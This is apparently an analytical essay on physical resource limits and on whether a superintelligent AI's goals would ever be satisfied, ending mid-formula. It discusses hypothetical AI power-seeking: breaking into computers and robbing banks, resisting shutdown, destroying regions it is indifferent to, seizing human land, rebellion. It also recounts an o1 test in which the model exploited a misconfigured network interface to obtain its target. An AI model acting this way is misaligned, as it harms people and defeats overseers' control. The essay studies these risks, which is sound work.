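Present energy use adds about 0.04 watts per square metre, a small fraction of the 2.7 that greenhouse gases add. For higher energy use, the formula gives the following results.

| Energy use, compared with now | Waste heat (watts per square metre) | Warming (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 4 | 1.2 |
| 500 | 20 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 11 |
| 10,000 | 400 | 80 |

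This warming would add to any from carbon dioxide, and it would happen even if the power plants emitted none. The model is rough and uses a single average temperature, but when Balbi and Lingam compared it with detailed climate simulations for industrial regions, it gave somewhat less warming (0.36 degrees against about 0.5).

"Waste Heat and Habitability" finds that if energy use grows steadily by 1 per cent a year, waste heat makes an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within about 1,000 years of the start of that growth. A rapid temperature rise of about 6 degrees might be enough to cause a worldwide collapse of biodiversity, and with a rise of about 42 degrees the planet could lose its liquid water.

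The waste heat from Musk's thousandfold increase in electricity use would warm the Earth by about 2 °C. His millionfold increase would bring the surface to around 400 °C, hot enough to melt lead, so a civilisation on that scale would have to use its energy away from Earth.

Solar power collected on the ground warms the Earth less than nuclear power does, because most of the sunlight would have warmed the Earth anyway. The extra heat comes only from light that the ground or clouds would have reflected. For perfectly black and perfectly efficient panels, Balbi and Lingam's formula gives extra heat equal to 30 per cent of the power collected, and real panels add more. Shulman's million watts per person would total about 400 times present energy use. Generating that much power would warm the Earth by more than 4 degrees with nuclear plants and by about 1.4 degrees with ideal panels. Power beamed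 down from collectors in space would all become extra heat, as nuclear power does.

Shulman regards heat as the limit on nuclear power on Earth and suggests that states might receive quotas for emitting it. Such a quota would have a positive shadow price even if energy were free, so a factory owner with a free reactor would still have to decide which machines to run.

In space, a system can add radiators as it grows. A flat black panel at 300 kelvin loses heat from both sides, so a data centre that uses a gigawatt needs about 1.1 square kilometres of panel, or more if sunlight falls on it. Hotter radiators can be much smaller, because doubling the temperature lets each square metre shed 16 times as much heat. If the computer is as hot as the radiator, doubling the temperature also doubles the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, so a given area of radiator could support 8 times as many erasures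 at the Landauer bound. A system could therefore do more computation by running hot if it is short of radiators, or by running cold if it is short of energy.

### Delay and deadlines

No signal can travel faster than light. The delay would matter little in a system that fitted in one building, but a very large system can't be compact because it needs enough surface area to radiate its waste heat. Suppose a system used the Sun's entire output and radiated the waste heat at 300 kelvin from the outside of a single shell. The shell would need an area of about 8 × 10²³ square metres, and so a radius of 1.7 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Light takes a little over 8 minutes to travel from the Sun to the Earth, so a message from one side of the shell to the other would take nearly half an hour.

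A message would take about 28 minutes to cross the shell, and an ordinary 3-gigahertz processor goes through about 5 trillion cycles in that time. Distant parts of the system would have to act on information that was very old relative to their processing speed, which would also limit how closely any centre could direct them. Running hotter would shrink the shell, but not by enough to matter, since a message would still take about 7 minutes to cross it at 600 kelvin. A question sent to the nearest star would take 8.5 years to get an answer.

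Signal delays matter at small scales too. In Lloyd's laptop, each bit could flip about 10 billion times while a signal crossed the machine's 10-centimetre width. He notes that a more compact computer suits calculations in which each step depends on the one before, while a more spread-out one suits work that can be divided up.

Using more energy can often save time, as when a car burns more fuel to go faster. But Steunebrink, Koutník and colleagues, in *Resource-Bounded Machines are Motivated to be Effective, Efficient, and Curious?*, treat time as a separate resource because extra energy doesn't always save time. Some deadlines are impossible to meet with any amount of energy, and many motors have a top speed that extra power can't raise. Cheap energy may even make time scarcer, because once energy no longer limits a project, its slowest step limits how fast it can go.

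### Matter and the machines that process it

In his series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder argues that once robots and AI had replaced human workers, growth would be limited by how fast physical equipment can make more of itself. He estimates this speed from official tables of what each American industry buys from the others, assuming that factories run at emergency rates and that all output goes into further growth.

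With present technology, the economy could then grow at a maximum rate of 1.15 a year, doubling about every 7 months. When Binder repeats the calculation with all energy free, the rate rises only to about 1.5, a doubling every five and a half months, and industries such as machine tools and steel become what limits growth. This is the clearest estimate of the effect in the two-job example.

But the result depends on the energy source. If the economy runs entirely on electricity from today's solar panels, the maximum rate falls to 0.48, and power generation is by far the tightest limit. Binder therefore designs a minimal solar power system with thin plastic panels that have to last only a year. Including storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, this system would generate the energy needed to build it in about 10 days, compared with roughly a year for current systems. So energy may be the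 bottleneck at first, but there seems to be a way past it. Binder thinks mining and smelting are unlikely to become the next bottleneck, but is less sure about chips and robots, which have longer supply chains.

AI data centres already face some limits that cheap energy would not remove. *AI's Hidden Mineral Crisis* (Amoah, Brown and colleagues, 2026) argues that the main constraints are power infrastructure, electrical equipment and mineral-processing capacity, more than the minerals in the chips.

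The raw materials are a different problem from the machines that process them. *The AI Industrial Explosion* compares the needs of Binder's solar system with known deposits. Iodine and caesium would exceed current reserves at around 100 terawatts, five times present energy use, and tin would do so before 1,000 terawatts. There are ways round some of this, such as taking iodine from seawater or designing panels without caesium. Binder says copper would begin to bind only once panels covered most of the land, but his own figures suggest it would happen sooner. Covering all land would supply about 6,000 terawatts and take 5.3 billion tonnes of copper, while known resources are 1.5 billion tonnes. That is enough for about 1,700 terawatts, with less than a third of the land covered. (Aluminium could replace much of the copper, as it already has in long-distance power lines.)

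There is a good case that mineral scarcity is not a hard limit. Shulman points out that miners have so far avoided running out of minerals by using more energy and better methods on poorer ores. Reserves include only what is worth mining now, so they grow when prices rise or technology improves. Using a metal also doesn't destroy it, so with enough energy and time, robots could recover almost every atom of copper from a worn-out cable and put it into a new one. Forethought's notes on Binder's work list raw-material scarcity as something that isn't a hard barrier.

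Even if recycling prevented all loss of materials, a system would still have to choose how to use them. Recycling lets it use the same copper again later, but not in two places at once. If all the available copper is already in working machines, building a new machine requires taking copper from an old one.

The open ocean is a natural example of abundant energy with scarce materials. Most of the sunlight that reaches the Earth falls on it, yet Shulman describes most of the open ocean as effectively a desert, because the nutrients that living things need sink to the bottom. Life is dense where currents bring them back up. More sunlight would not relieve the shortage, but he suggests that people could supply nutrients at the surface with floating platforms, so the shortage is partly due to a lack of organisation.

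### Dyson swarms and dismantling the Sun

Materials would probably not prevent a Dyson swarm either. A sphere with the radius of Mercury's orbit has an area of about 4.2 × 10²² square metres. Binder's panels weigh 100 grams per square metre, so enough to cover the sphere would weigh a little over 1 per cent as much as Mercury. Their plastic wouldn't survive there, where sunlight is almost seven times as strong as at the Earth, but the swarm could be dozens of times heavier and still weigh less than Mercury. The swarm would need a gap for the Earth to keep its sunlight.

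Some writers think the Sun's matter would be more useful to a superintelligent system than its light. The essay *On Eating the Sun* starts from Lloyd's result that a computer's speed is proportional to its energy, most of which is locked up in its mass. If reversible computing lets computers run on little energy, the system is limited by the material available to build them. The Sun contains nearly all the mass within 4 light-years. *On Eating the Sun* predicts that advanced AI will turn at least half of the Sun into computers, supporting machinery and fuel, probably within 10,000 years.

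The Sun shines by converting about 4 million tonnes of mass into energy every second. At that rate, it would convert only about 0.03 per cent of its mass over the next 5 billion years. Even a swarm of solar collectors that captured all its light during that time would leave the other 99.97 per cent of the Sun's mass unused.

But this argument requires the system to lift matter out of the Sun, compute reversibly on a huge scale, and extract the energy in mass without blowing up the computer, and nobody knows how to do any of these. Lloyd warns that some of his limits may be impossible to reach. The Sun is also mostly hydrogen and helium, which are poor materials for chips unless the system can turn them into other elements. The essay is more convincing about what an extremely ambitious system would run short of. Such a system would treat matter and energy as nearly the same resource, as Korinek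 suggested, and sunlight would be only a small part of its supply.

### How fast the supply can grow

Expanding to other stars would add resources, but at a limited rate. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* argued that territory grows at most with the square or cube of time while reproduction is exponential, so it is hard to avoid eventual fights over land. If a system expanded in every direction at the speed of light through evenly spread resources, after *t* years it would fill a sphere with a radius of *t* light-years, and its volume would be growing by a fraction 3/*t* each year. That is 2 per cent after 150 years, the same as humanity's average growth in energy use, and 0.3 per cent after 1,000 years. A system whose demand for resources keeps growing at a steady percentage rate will eventually need more than this expansion can supply.

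The total within reach is also shrinking. Because the expansion of the universe is speeding up, a signal sent today could never reach galaxies that are now more than about 17 billion light-years away. The region within that distance is roughly 5 per cent of the volume we can observe. Each year, its boundary moves in by one light-year (measured in today's distances), and about one part in 5 or 6 billion of the reachable volume is permanently lost. No human project would need to account for this loss, but a system that valued every galaxy would lose access to several of them for each year it delayed.

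### When each limit would bind

The table shows how many times energy use could double from today's 20 terawatts before reaching each of the main limits. It assumes that demand keeps growing at the stated rate.

| Limit | Multiple of present use | Doublings | Time at 2 per cent a year | Time if use doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current iodine and caesium reserves, for Binder's solar system | 5 | 2–3 | 80 years | 2–3 years |
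| Known copper resources, for the same system | 85 | 6–7 | 220 years | 6–7 years |
| Waste heat that warms the Earth by 6 °C, without solar power | 500 | 9 | 310 years | 9 years |
| All the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 8,500 | 13 | 460 years | 13 years |
| The Sun's whole output | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 44 | 1,500 years | 44 years |

If energy use grew by 2 per cent a year, it would be about four times the present level by 2100, and its waste heat would warm the Earth by only about a twentieth of a degree. The limits that matter this century would then be those on equipment and processing, which Amoah and colleagues describe. If an automated economy doubled every year, it could reach every limit in the table except the Sun's output on Earth well before 2100. The total supply of sunlight and the delay across a swarm would matter only to a system approaching the scale of a star, and the shrinking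 of the reachable universe only to one expanding to other galaxies.

Physical limits matter much less for a goal of fixed size. Giving 10 billion people 10 kilowatts each, about what the average American now uses across all forms of energy, would take 100 terawatts. The Sun emits nearly 4 trillion times that much. Even if none of the 100 terawatts came from solar power, the waste heat would warm the Earth by only about 0.06 degrees.

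## Whether a system's goals would ever be satisfied

With the Sun's whole output, a superintelligent system would have far more energy than it could use if its goal were to keep 10 billion people comfortable. Energy would still be scarce if the system had another benevolent goal, to create as many comfortable lives as possible, because the Sun could support about 4 × 10²² people at 10 kilowatts each and the system would want to support more.

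### Why most goals give a reason to want more

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to acquire resources. His standard example is a chess robot that wants only to win as many games as it can against good players. The robot needs computing power for its search, and *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that money would buy it chess books and tutors. The robot therefore has a reason to break into computers and rob banks, even though its goal includes neither computers nor money. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro generalises this to space, time, matter and free energy (in the thermodynamic sense), since having more of them helps with almost any goal.

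He calls these tendencies "drives" and says they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Much of the later argument has been about how hard that would be.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, *instrumental convergence*. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) argues that some intermediate goals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. In his view, even a superintelligence without rivals would have uses for more than the computers needed to run its own mind. With mature technology, it could turn matter and energy into almost anything, and a single self-copying probe could start colonising much of the observable universe. Even a system that cared only about its home planet could use distant resources to calculate better ways of running it and to build defences around it.

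Bostrom argues that a system would keep seeking resources when they are cheap, because even a very small benefit is enough to justify a very small cost. People who expect abundance instead treat cheap resources as a reason for the system to stop seeking more.

Bostrom allows for exceptions. A system that has no easy way to get resources or turn them into something useful may find expansion not worth the effort, and a latecomer may find that others have already taken everything. He also says that nobody fully understands how the possible existence of other superintelligences would change the argument. These exceptions depend on the system's circumstances, but its goal can also give it reason not to expand. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible.

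### Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) uses a mathematical model to examine whether a powerful AI would leave alone the places it doesn't care about.

The model divides the world into regions, each in some state. At each time step, the agent chooses an action in every region, and the action changes that region's state. The agent also divides a pool of resources among the regions, and it can't use the same resource in two regions at once. The resources it puts into a region determine which actions it can take there, and those actions may use up resources or produce new ones. The agent scores the final state of each region, adds up the scores, and follows whichever strategy gives the highest total.

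The agent is *indifferent* to a region if it gives every state of that region the same score. A "cheap lunch" is a plan for a region that may need some resources to start with but returns them all and produces something extra, as solar panels do when they generate more energy than it took to make them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove three theorems:

1. If a region to which the agent is indifferent offers a cheap lunch, and the resources to start it are idle under some optimal strategy, then at least one optimal strategy extracts resources from that region.
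2. If those extra resources would also allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could get without them, then every optimal strategy extracts resources from the region.
3. The second result still holds if the agent cares slightly about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than the most that the region's state could matter to it.

They illustrate this with a toy world in which each region is a row of bits. Burning a bit destroys it and yields one unit of energy, and changing a 0 to a 1 uses one unit. Suppose the agent wants as many 1s as possible in region A, which has four 0s, and is indifferent to region B, which has four intact bits. Using only A, it could burn two bits and change the other two, for a score of 2. If it burns all four bits in B instead, it can change all four in A, for a score of 4. Every optimal strategy therefore destroys B.

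But suppose the agent has no use for more than two 1s. It can now get the highest possible score without B, so the second theorem no longer applies. The first still does, because burning B is exactly as good as sparing it. The model doesn't determine which the agent would choose. The second, stronger theorem therefore depends on the agent's goal not being satiated.

The result also assumes that the agent finds the best of all possible strategies, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge no real system could do. It further assumes that the agent stands outside the world it acts on, that regions affect each other only through the agent's resources, and that the agent values only the final state, so it can't object to stealing as such. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that results with such specific assumptions give limited support to a claim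 about a wide range of goals and situations.

The model can be used to rebut the common argument that an AI would leave the Earth alone because space has so much more energy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares note that a square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and that the living things on it hold about another 10⁸ joules. An agent could take this as well as the energy in space. Anyone arguing that an indifferent agent would leave it has to show that the agent would lose more by taking it than it would gain.

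### Three goals and a millionfold increase

The table compares three goals as a system's resources grow from 1 unit to 1,000,000. A linear goal gains 1 point for every unit, a logarithmic goal gains 1 point for every tenfold increase, and a capped goal gains 1 point for every unit up to a maximum of 10.

| Resources | Linear goal | Logarithmic goal | Capped goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
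| 10 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 3 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 6 | 10 |
| Gain from one more unit | 1 | 0.0000004 | 0 |

Only the capped goal is ever fully satisfied. Under the logarithmic goal, the value of an additional unit of resources falls about a millionfold but never reaches zero, and going from 500,000 units to a million adds exactly as much value as going from one unit to two.

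The logarithmic goal makes a system much more cautious. Suppose a system with a million units could take a bet that would leave it with a trillion if it won and one if it lost. With the linear goal, it would accept if its chance of winning was better than about one in a million. With the logarithmic goal, it would need better than even odds, and with the capped goal, it would refuse unless it was certain to win. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to prefer, for example, a certain $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. Such an AI might accept a modest payment rather than attempt a rebellion that would probably fail. Resources would still be scarce for it, but it would have less reason to fight over them.

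A real system may have many goals at once. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses human preferences as an example. A diver who runs short of oxygen will fight to reach the surface, but people on land don't stockpile oxygen. Their wish to improve the world has no such limit, and one limitless preference is enough to keep them from ever being fully satisfied. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that an AI with many complicated preferences would probably have at least one that it could never fully satisfy.

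The arithmetic is right, but the strength of the insatiable preference also matters. Suppose a system has the capped goal from the table and also gains a billionth of a point from each further unit of resources. Out of a million units, it would use 10 for its main goal and the other 999,990 for the insatiable preference. But those 999,990 units would add only about 0.001 points, so to get them it would accept at most a one-in-ten-thousand risk of losing everything. Even a very weak insatiable preference is enough to make the system use all its leftover resources, but not to make it take large risks or give up much else that it values.

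### What more resources can do for a capped goal

A system with a capped goal might still seek more resources to make sure it has succeeded. Bostrom's example is an AI that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could count them again, check that each meets the specifications, and test the testing equipment. Each check would add less certainty than the last, but if checking used no scarce resources and the AI had nothing better to do, it would never stop.

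The benefit of further checks shrinks quickly. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that something is wrong with the paperclips, and each check removes nine-tenths of the remaining risk. After eight checks, the chance of failure is one in a billion, so further checks could add at most a billionth of the goal's value, even if they used all the resources in the universe. If each check also had a one-in-a-billion chance of damaging the paperclips, a ninth would do more harm than good. A preference for leaving other planets alone would also stop the AI from using them for more checks, even if that preference had only a millionth of the main goal's weight.

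The remaining benefit is therefore negligible if the system cares even slightly about something else, or if getting and using resources has any real drawback or risk. It determines the system's behaviour only when there is no reason against pursuing it. That is a very specific assumption, though it describes the indifferent agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model.

Defence is different because the threat can grow. Suppose a system's chance of surviving an attack equals its share of the two sides' combined resources. For a 99 per cent chance, it needs 99 units against a rival with 1 unit, and 99 million against a rival with a million. No fixed amount is enough if rivals can keep growing, so a capped goal can produce an unlimited demand for defence. Yudkowsky and Soares mention two threats, aliens who might arrive millions of years from now and people who might build a second superintelligence.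 A system would need far less if defence were much easier than attack, or if it could be confident that no rival would ever appear.

Tarsney distinguishes agents that are "easy to please" from those that are "hard to please". In one of his examples, simplified here to ten possible outcomes, an agent can either rule out one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely, or raise one outcome's probability to 3 in 12 and leave each of the others at 1 in 12. An agent that dislikes only one outcome should rule it out, because this guarantees success, while the second option would succeed 11 times in 12. If the agent likes only one outcome, it should raise that outcome's probability, which gives it a 1 in 4 chance of success instead of 1 in 9. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown. A system with an easily satisfied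 goal may still seek power, but mainly to prevent disasters.

### Whether modest systems would stay modest

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky argues against counting on AIs with modest goals, partly because companies wouldn't settle for them. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a 1-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, he says, the company would consider it a failure and build another. If OpenAI stopped, Meta or some other company would carry on. *Can we just make it lazy?*, from the book's supplement, adds that customers don't want an AI that is lazy about their requests.

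This is a good argument against expecting every AI to be lazy, but customers pay for hard work on their own tasks, which doesn't require goals that can never be satisfied. An accountant would want an AI that checks a tax return all night, but not one that then seizes a data centre to check it again. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, expects the leading companies to prefer AIs with limited scope for this reason. It concedes that this preference may weaken as AI approaches superintelligence, because people will hand over more authority and companies may feel they are in a race. Yudkowsky also needs only one exception, since a single system with unlimited goals could use up the resources the others left.

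His other argument concerns *satisficers*, agents that accept any plan that is good enough. The economist Herbert Simon proposed the idea in 1956. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* describes one with a target of nine expected paperclips, which it meets once it is 90 per cent sure that it has made ten. Unlike a maximiser with a capped goal, it has no reason to keep counting them. But a satisficer could meet its target by building a maximiser to do the work. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call building a powerful sub-agent "a surefire way to satisfice", and Yudkowsky compares it to a lazy person who finds that the laziest course is to create a genie that isn't lazy.

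This shows only that a satisficer might build a maximiser. Suppose an ordinary paperclip machine has a 95 per cent chance of making ten paperclips, and a newly built maximiser has a 99.99 per cent chance. Both are good enough, so the satisficer has no reason to prefer either. If its designers added a rule to choose the acceptable plan that uses the fewest resources, it would choose the ordinary machine. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes agents that try to make the expected value of some quantity equal to a target. If the target were ten paperclips, a maximiser that made a trillion would far overshoot it.

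Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that rules like these would hold. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, they say that a system that pushes the world in some direction without limit has a simpler and more stable structure than one that pushes only a little and builds nothing that pushes harder. This is their judgement about what research has found so far, and it may be right. But saying that a lasting satisficer would be difficult to build is weaker than showing that a satisficer would want to stop being one.

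### Whether trained systems have goals like these

Both sides of this debate cite chess programs. Yudkowsky notes that Stockfish, one of the strongest, fights for every pawn, and that no equally simple version would win as often while conceding a pawn or two. The LessWrong reply notes that chess programs consider only legal moves and never try to hack their way out of the game. Omohundro's robot breaks into computers because its goal concerns how many games it wins in the world as a whole. Real chess programs are superhuman without such a goal, so an AI can try extremely hard within a narrow scope.

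General-purpose AIs, however, are not confined to a board. Yudkowsky describes a security test of o1, a model OpenAI released in 2024, in which the program o1 was supposed to break into failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a badly configured control interface, and used it to start a new copy of the program with a command that printed the secret text o1 was supposed to find. This is evidence that training on hard problems makes an AI persistent and resourceful in ways its developers didn't plan, but much weaker evidence that an AI will seek more resources than a task needs.

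Yudkowsky also thinks that goals about the whole world are simpler than goals with limits on space, time and effort. If training produces a jumble of goals, he expects at least one of them to benefit from a little more energy, however much the AI already has. According to the LessWrong reply, an agent can also have preferences about its own actions. For example, one could train a trading agent that cares only about profit, then train a second agent to copy its legal trades and otherwise do nothing. The second agent also maximises a utility function, but it wouldn't break the law for profit. This might roughly double the cost of training and, by the reply's own account, wouldn't help if the first agent was already powerful enough to be dangerous.

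In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He argues that an AI with several goals might likewise find power useful without seeking it at everyone else's expense. As evidence, he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. That refusal is weak evidence about how a superintelligence would act, but the distinction between what is useful to an agent and what it would pursue is sound.

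Thorstad also criticises a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. It shows, roughly, that under most ways of shuffling the rewards an agent attaches to different states of the world, the agent does best by keeping its options open, and so by avoiding being shut down. Thorstad imagines replacing the single "shut down" state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, which the agent can never leave. If the network is large enough, the same theorem implies that the agent does best by entering it under most ways of shuffling the rewards. A sensible agent would presumably see these states as much the same, in which case we can learn little about what real agents want from the number of states, in this example or the original one.

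Thorstad's objections are more about how a system would get resources than whether it would have a use for them. A scrupulous superintelligence with a linear goal might take nothing from anyone and still find its own resources scarce. Tarsney, who defends part of the convergence argument, adds that the argument predicts behaviour best for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, because almost any goal would make such power attractive.

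Some goals may be easy to satisfy. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests that developers should consider satisfying some of the preferences AIs develop unintentionally, such as wanting high scores, if doing so is safe and takes few resources. It focuses on an AI that mostly wants to help and couldn't plausibly overpower its developers.

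### Whether competition favours systems that expand

Even if most systems had modest goals, the others might end up with most of the resources. Suppose one system is content with 1 unit, and another starts with a millionth of a unit but doubles its holdings every year. The second catches up after 20 years and has about a thousand times as much after 30. This can happen without the modest system losing anything, as long as there are unclaimed resources and nobody stops the other system from taking them.

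Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, considers a harsher version in his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?* He starts with the "strategy-stealing assumption", that agents with good values can gather resources by the same methods as anyone else and differ only in how they use them. A system that wanted happy lives and one that wanted paperclips would then expand equally fast. The assumption could fail against what he calls "locusts", systems that value growth and consumption for their own sake. A locust might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster, which would make no sense for a system that wanted the galaxy for something else. Two paperclip makers in a wasteful race could both gain by agreeing to slow down, but a locust would have no reason to agree because it wants the burning itself.

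How much this matters depends partly on whether others can defend what they have. One reader of the talk thought there was about an 80 per cent chance that defence has the advantage in space, and so estimated that unrestricted competition with locusts would lose only about 20 per cent of the future's value. Carlsmith is surprised that people are so confident about space warfare. He also thinks a locust world might not be worthless, since its inhabitants would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships and might be conscious.

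The obvious remedy is to ban creating locusts or to limit how fast systems can expand. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably need a good deal of such restriction, but the control this requires frightens him because it could lead to tyranny or stagnation. Without it, easily satisfied systems could become very common and still hold only a small share of all resources, while systems that wanted more held most of the rest.

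## Whether a superintelligent system would stop trading with others

A superintelligent system could stop trading with people for two opposite reasons. A satiated system would have no use for anything people own, while one with unlimited wants would be short of resources and might take what people own instead of paying for it. Those who expect such a system to keep paying usually cite the theory of comparative advantage.

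### Comparative advantage

A party has a *comparative advantage* in a product if it gives up less of other products to make it than another party would. Yudkowsky explains this with two imaginary countries. Freedonia needs 6 hours of labour to make 10 hotdogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch, so it is slower at both. Each country wants 30 hotdogs and 30 buns.

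| | Freedonia makes | Hours | Sylvania makes | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without trade | 30 hotdogs, 30 buns | 18 + 8 = 26 | 30 hotdogs, 30 buns | 30 + 20 = 50 |
| With trade | 15 hotdogs, 60 buns | 9 + 16 = 25 | 45 hotdogs | 45 |

Freedonia then swaps 30 buns for 15 hotdogs, which leaves each country with 30 of both. Trade saves Freedonia 1 hour and Sylvania 5, because Freedonia could make 2.25 buns in the time it spends on a hotdog, while Sylvania could make only 1.5. Both gain at any rate between those two, such as 2 buns for a hotdog.

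The swap would still produce a gain if Freedonia were a million times faster at everything, because only the ratios matter. But it would then save Freedonia less than four thousandths of a second, and the trouble of arranging the swap could easily outweigh that.

The example also assumes that Sylvania keeps its land and people whether or not it trades, and that Freedonia can't gain more by seizing them. According to *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, comparative advantage will lead an AI to trade with people who already have some protection, but it doesn't provide that protection. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that the theory determines who should do which task to get the most output, but not whether the pay is enough to live on. After the car arrived, horses could still pull carts, but their work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them.

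### When land is worth more than the work done on it

Suppose a person with a plot of land makes goods that a superintelligent system values at 10 a year, and sells them for 4, just enough to live on. The system gains 6 a year from the trade. Its own machines could produce goods worth 100 a year on the same plot. If seizing the plot costs the system 1 a year, it gains 99 a year by taking the land. Trade is better for the system only if seizing the plot would cost more than 94 a year.

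If something prevents theft, the system can rent the plot for, say, 50 a year, and both sides do much better than before. The owner lives off the land's value rather than work. But a tenant who makes 10 a year can't match the system's bid of up to 100, and loses the plot without any theft. A reader in *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, the forum discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, compares this to farmers who can't afford their rent because mechanised cotton plantations outbid them.

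A rough estimate suggests that a superintelligent system could gain more by using land to power computers than by growing food for people it trades with. The world has about 2,000 square metres of cropland per person. If sunlight there averages 200 watts per square metre and solar panels convert a fifth of it, each person's share would supply 80 kilowatts. That could run 4,000 computers as efficient as a 20-watt human brain. To justify growing food on that land instead, an hour of the person's work would have to be worth as much as an hour of work by all 4,000 computers.

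However, human work might keep some value for a long time. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, suggest that people may stay better than AI at an odd assortment of tasks, or that AIs trained on human writing may prefer people to do certain things. *AGI will not make labor worthless* expects people to avoid the fate of horses, whose labor machines replaced, because people are far from perfect substitutes for AI and will control the wealth it creates. Even an AI that was better at everything might leave some work to people because its processors had more valuable uses.

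That last point depends on processors being limited. As Mohseni (2026) notes in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, the economics writer Noah Smith argues that well-paid jobs could survive for this reason. He makes an exception for a world in which energy can be turned into computing, because it could then be profitable to starve people to make more AI. People who expect abundance rely on this substitution to make everything else cheap, but it is bad for anyone who lives by selling their labour. Unlimited energy would remove the problem, since the system would have no reason to take sunlight from farmland. The danger comes when energy is cheap enough to turn into computing but still limited.

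### The price of the Earth's sunlight

Some people expect superintelligent systems to leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Yudkowsky answers by working out what it would cost a system to leave a hole in its Dyson swarm. The Earth has a radius *r* of 6,400 kilometres and is at a distance *R* of 150 million kilometres from the Sun, so the share of the Sun's light that it intercepts is

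π*r*²/4π*R*² = *r*²/4*R*² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

The French businessman Bernard Arnault has a fortune of $170 billion, and the same share of it is about $77. Yudkowsky argues that Arnault won't send you $77 just because he has $170 billion. He wouldn't pay you $77 for an Oreo either, even if it were worth that much to him, because he can buy Oreos for less elsewhere.

The calculation is correct, but a hole of that size might not be enough. The Earth moves, so unless the collectors could turn aside as it passed, the swarm would need a gap all along the Earth's orbit. That gap would take up a fraction *r*/*R* of the sphere, equivalent to about $7 million of Arnault's fortune. Waste heat would be a more serious problem. One reader noted that the Earth might receive about as much infrared from the swarm as sunlight from the Sun. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, this would warm the surface by more than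 50 °C unless the system pointed its radiators elsewhere or shielded the planet.

The $77 figure also applies only to a finished swarm. While a system is still confined to the Earth, sparing the parts that people use would mean giving up a large share of its resources.

But keeping people alive doesn't take all the sunlight. Yudkowsky estimates that 8 billion human bodies need 800 gigawatts, or 100 watts each. That is about 2 parts in 10¹⁵ of the Sun's output. The same share of Arnault's fortune would be less than a twentieth of a cent.

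The calculation refutes the idea that a system with no interest in people would spare them because it had so much else. Such a system would have no reason to give up even the small share of resources that sparing them would require. The calculation doesn't show that a system with slight concern for people would refuse to spare them, and Yudkowsky doesn't claim that it does. He says that Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive cookie if he wanted to, and that whether he does depends almost entirely on whether he wants to.

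### How much concern would be enough

Abundance matters a great deal if a system cares about people at all. Suppose a system could score 1 point by using everything within the swarm's reach for its own ends. Leaving a hole in the swarm to let sunlight reach Earth would lower its score by 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ points, so it would leave the hole if it valued humanity's survival at even a billionth of a point.

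Readers of the essay disagreed about whether to expect even that much. One pointed out that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, more than a million times the $77. Another replied that he gives to causes he chooses, such as rebuilding Notre-Dame, and that humans are not an obvious cause for an AI to choose. A third imagined Arnault taking over your company, which was making $77 a year, and you asking him for that much as a pension so that you don't starve. This seems closer to humanity's position, since people would be asking to keep something they already have. But we expect Arnault to agree because he is human, and a superintelligent system might not share his sympathies.

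Slight concern could also be too little, or concern for the wrong thing. A system that would pay $1 to save your life would still let you die if it were taking the Earth apart and a place in an artificial habitat cost more than $1. It might also care about something that only resembles human welfare, and fill the world with chips that imitate one part of a human brain. Another reader asked why an AI with a trillionth of its preferences devoted to protecting the weak couldn't have another trillionth devoted to enjoying power over them.

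Mohseni uses a formal model to work out how much concern is enough. Let *α* be the weight, between 0 and 1, that an AI puts on human welfare as opposed to its own goal. Let *κ* be what it could produce for that goal from all available resources, *x* the share of resources that people need to be as well off as they were before AI, and *b* their welfare at that time, which the model sets at 0.63. Once the AI no longer needs people for anything, they can stay that well off only if

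*α* ≥ *κx*/(*κx* + *b*).

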